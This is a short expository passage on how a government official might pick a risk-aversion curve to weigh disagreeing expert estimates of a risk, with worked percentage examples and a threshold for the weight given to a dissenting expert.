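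The shape of the curve reflects how cautious the government wants to be, which a survey of experts can't determine. An official can test a curve on a simpler case, such as an equal chance that the risk is 95% or practically zero. Under the logarithmic curve, this is as bad as a known risk of 78%, and under the more cautious curve, a known risk of 90%. An official who finds both figures too high should choose a straighter curve, and will then need to give the dissenter more than 7% of the weight before adopting the policy.
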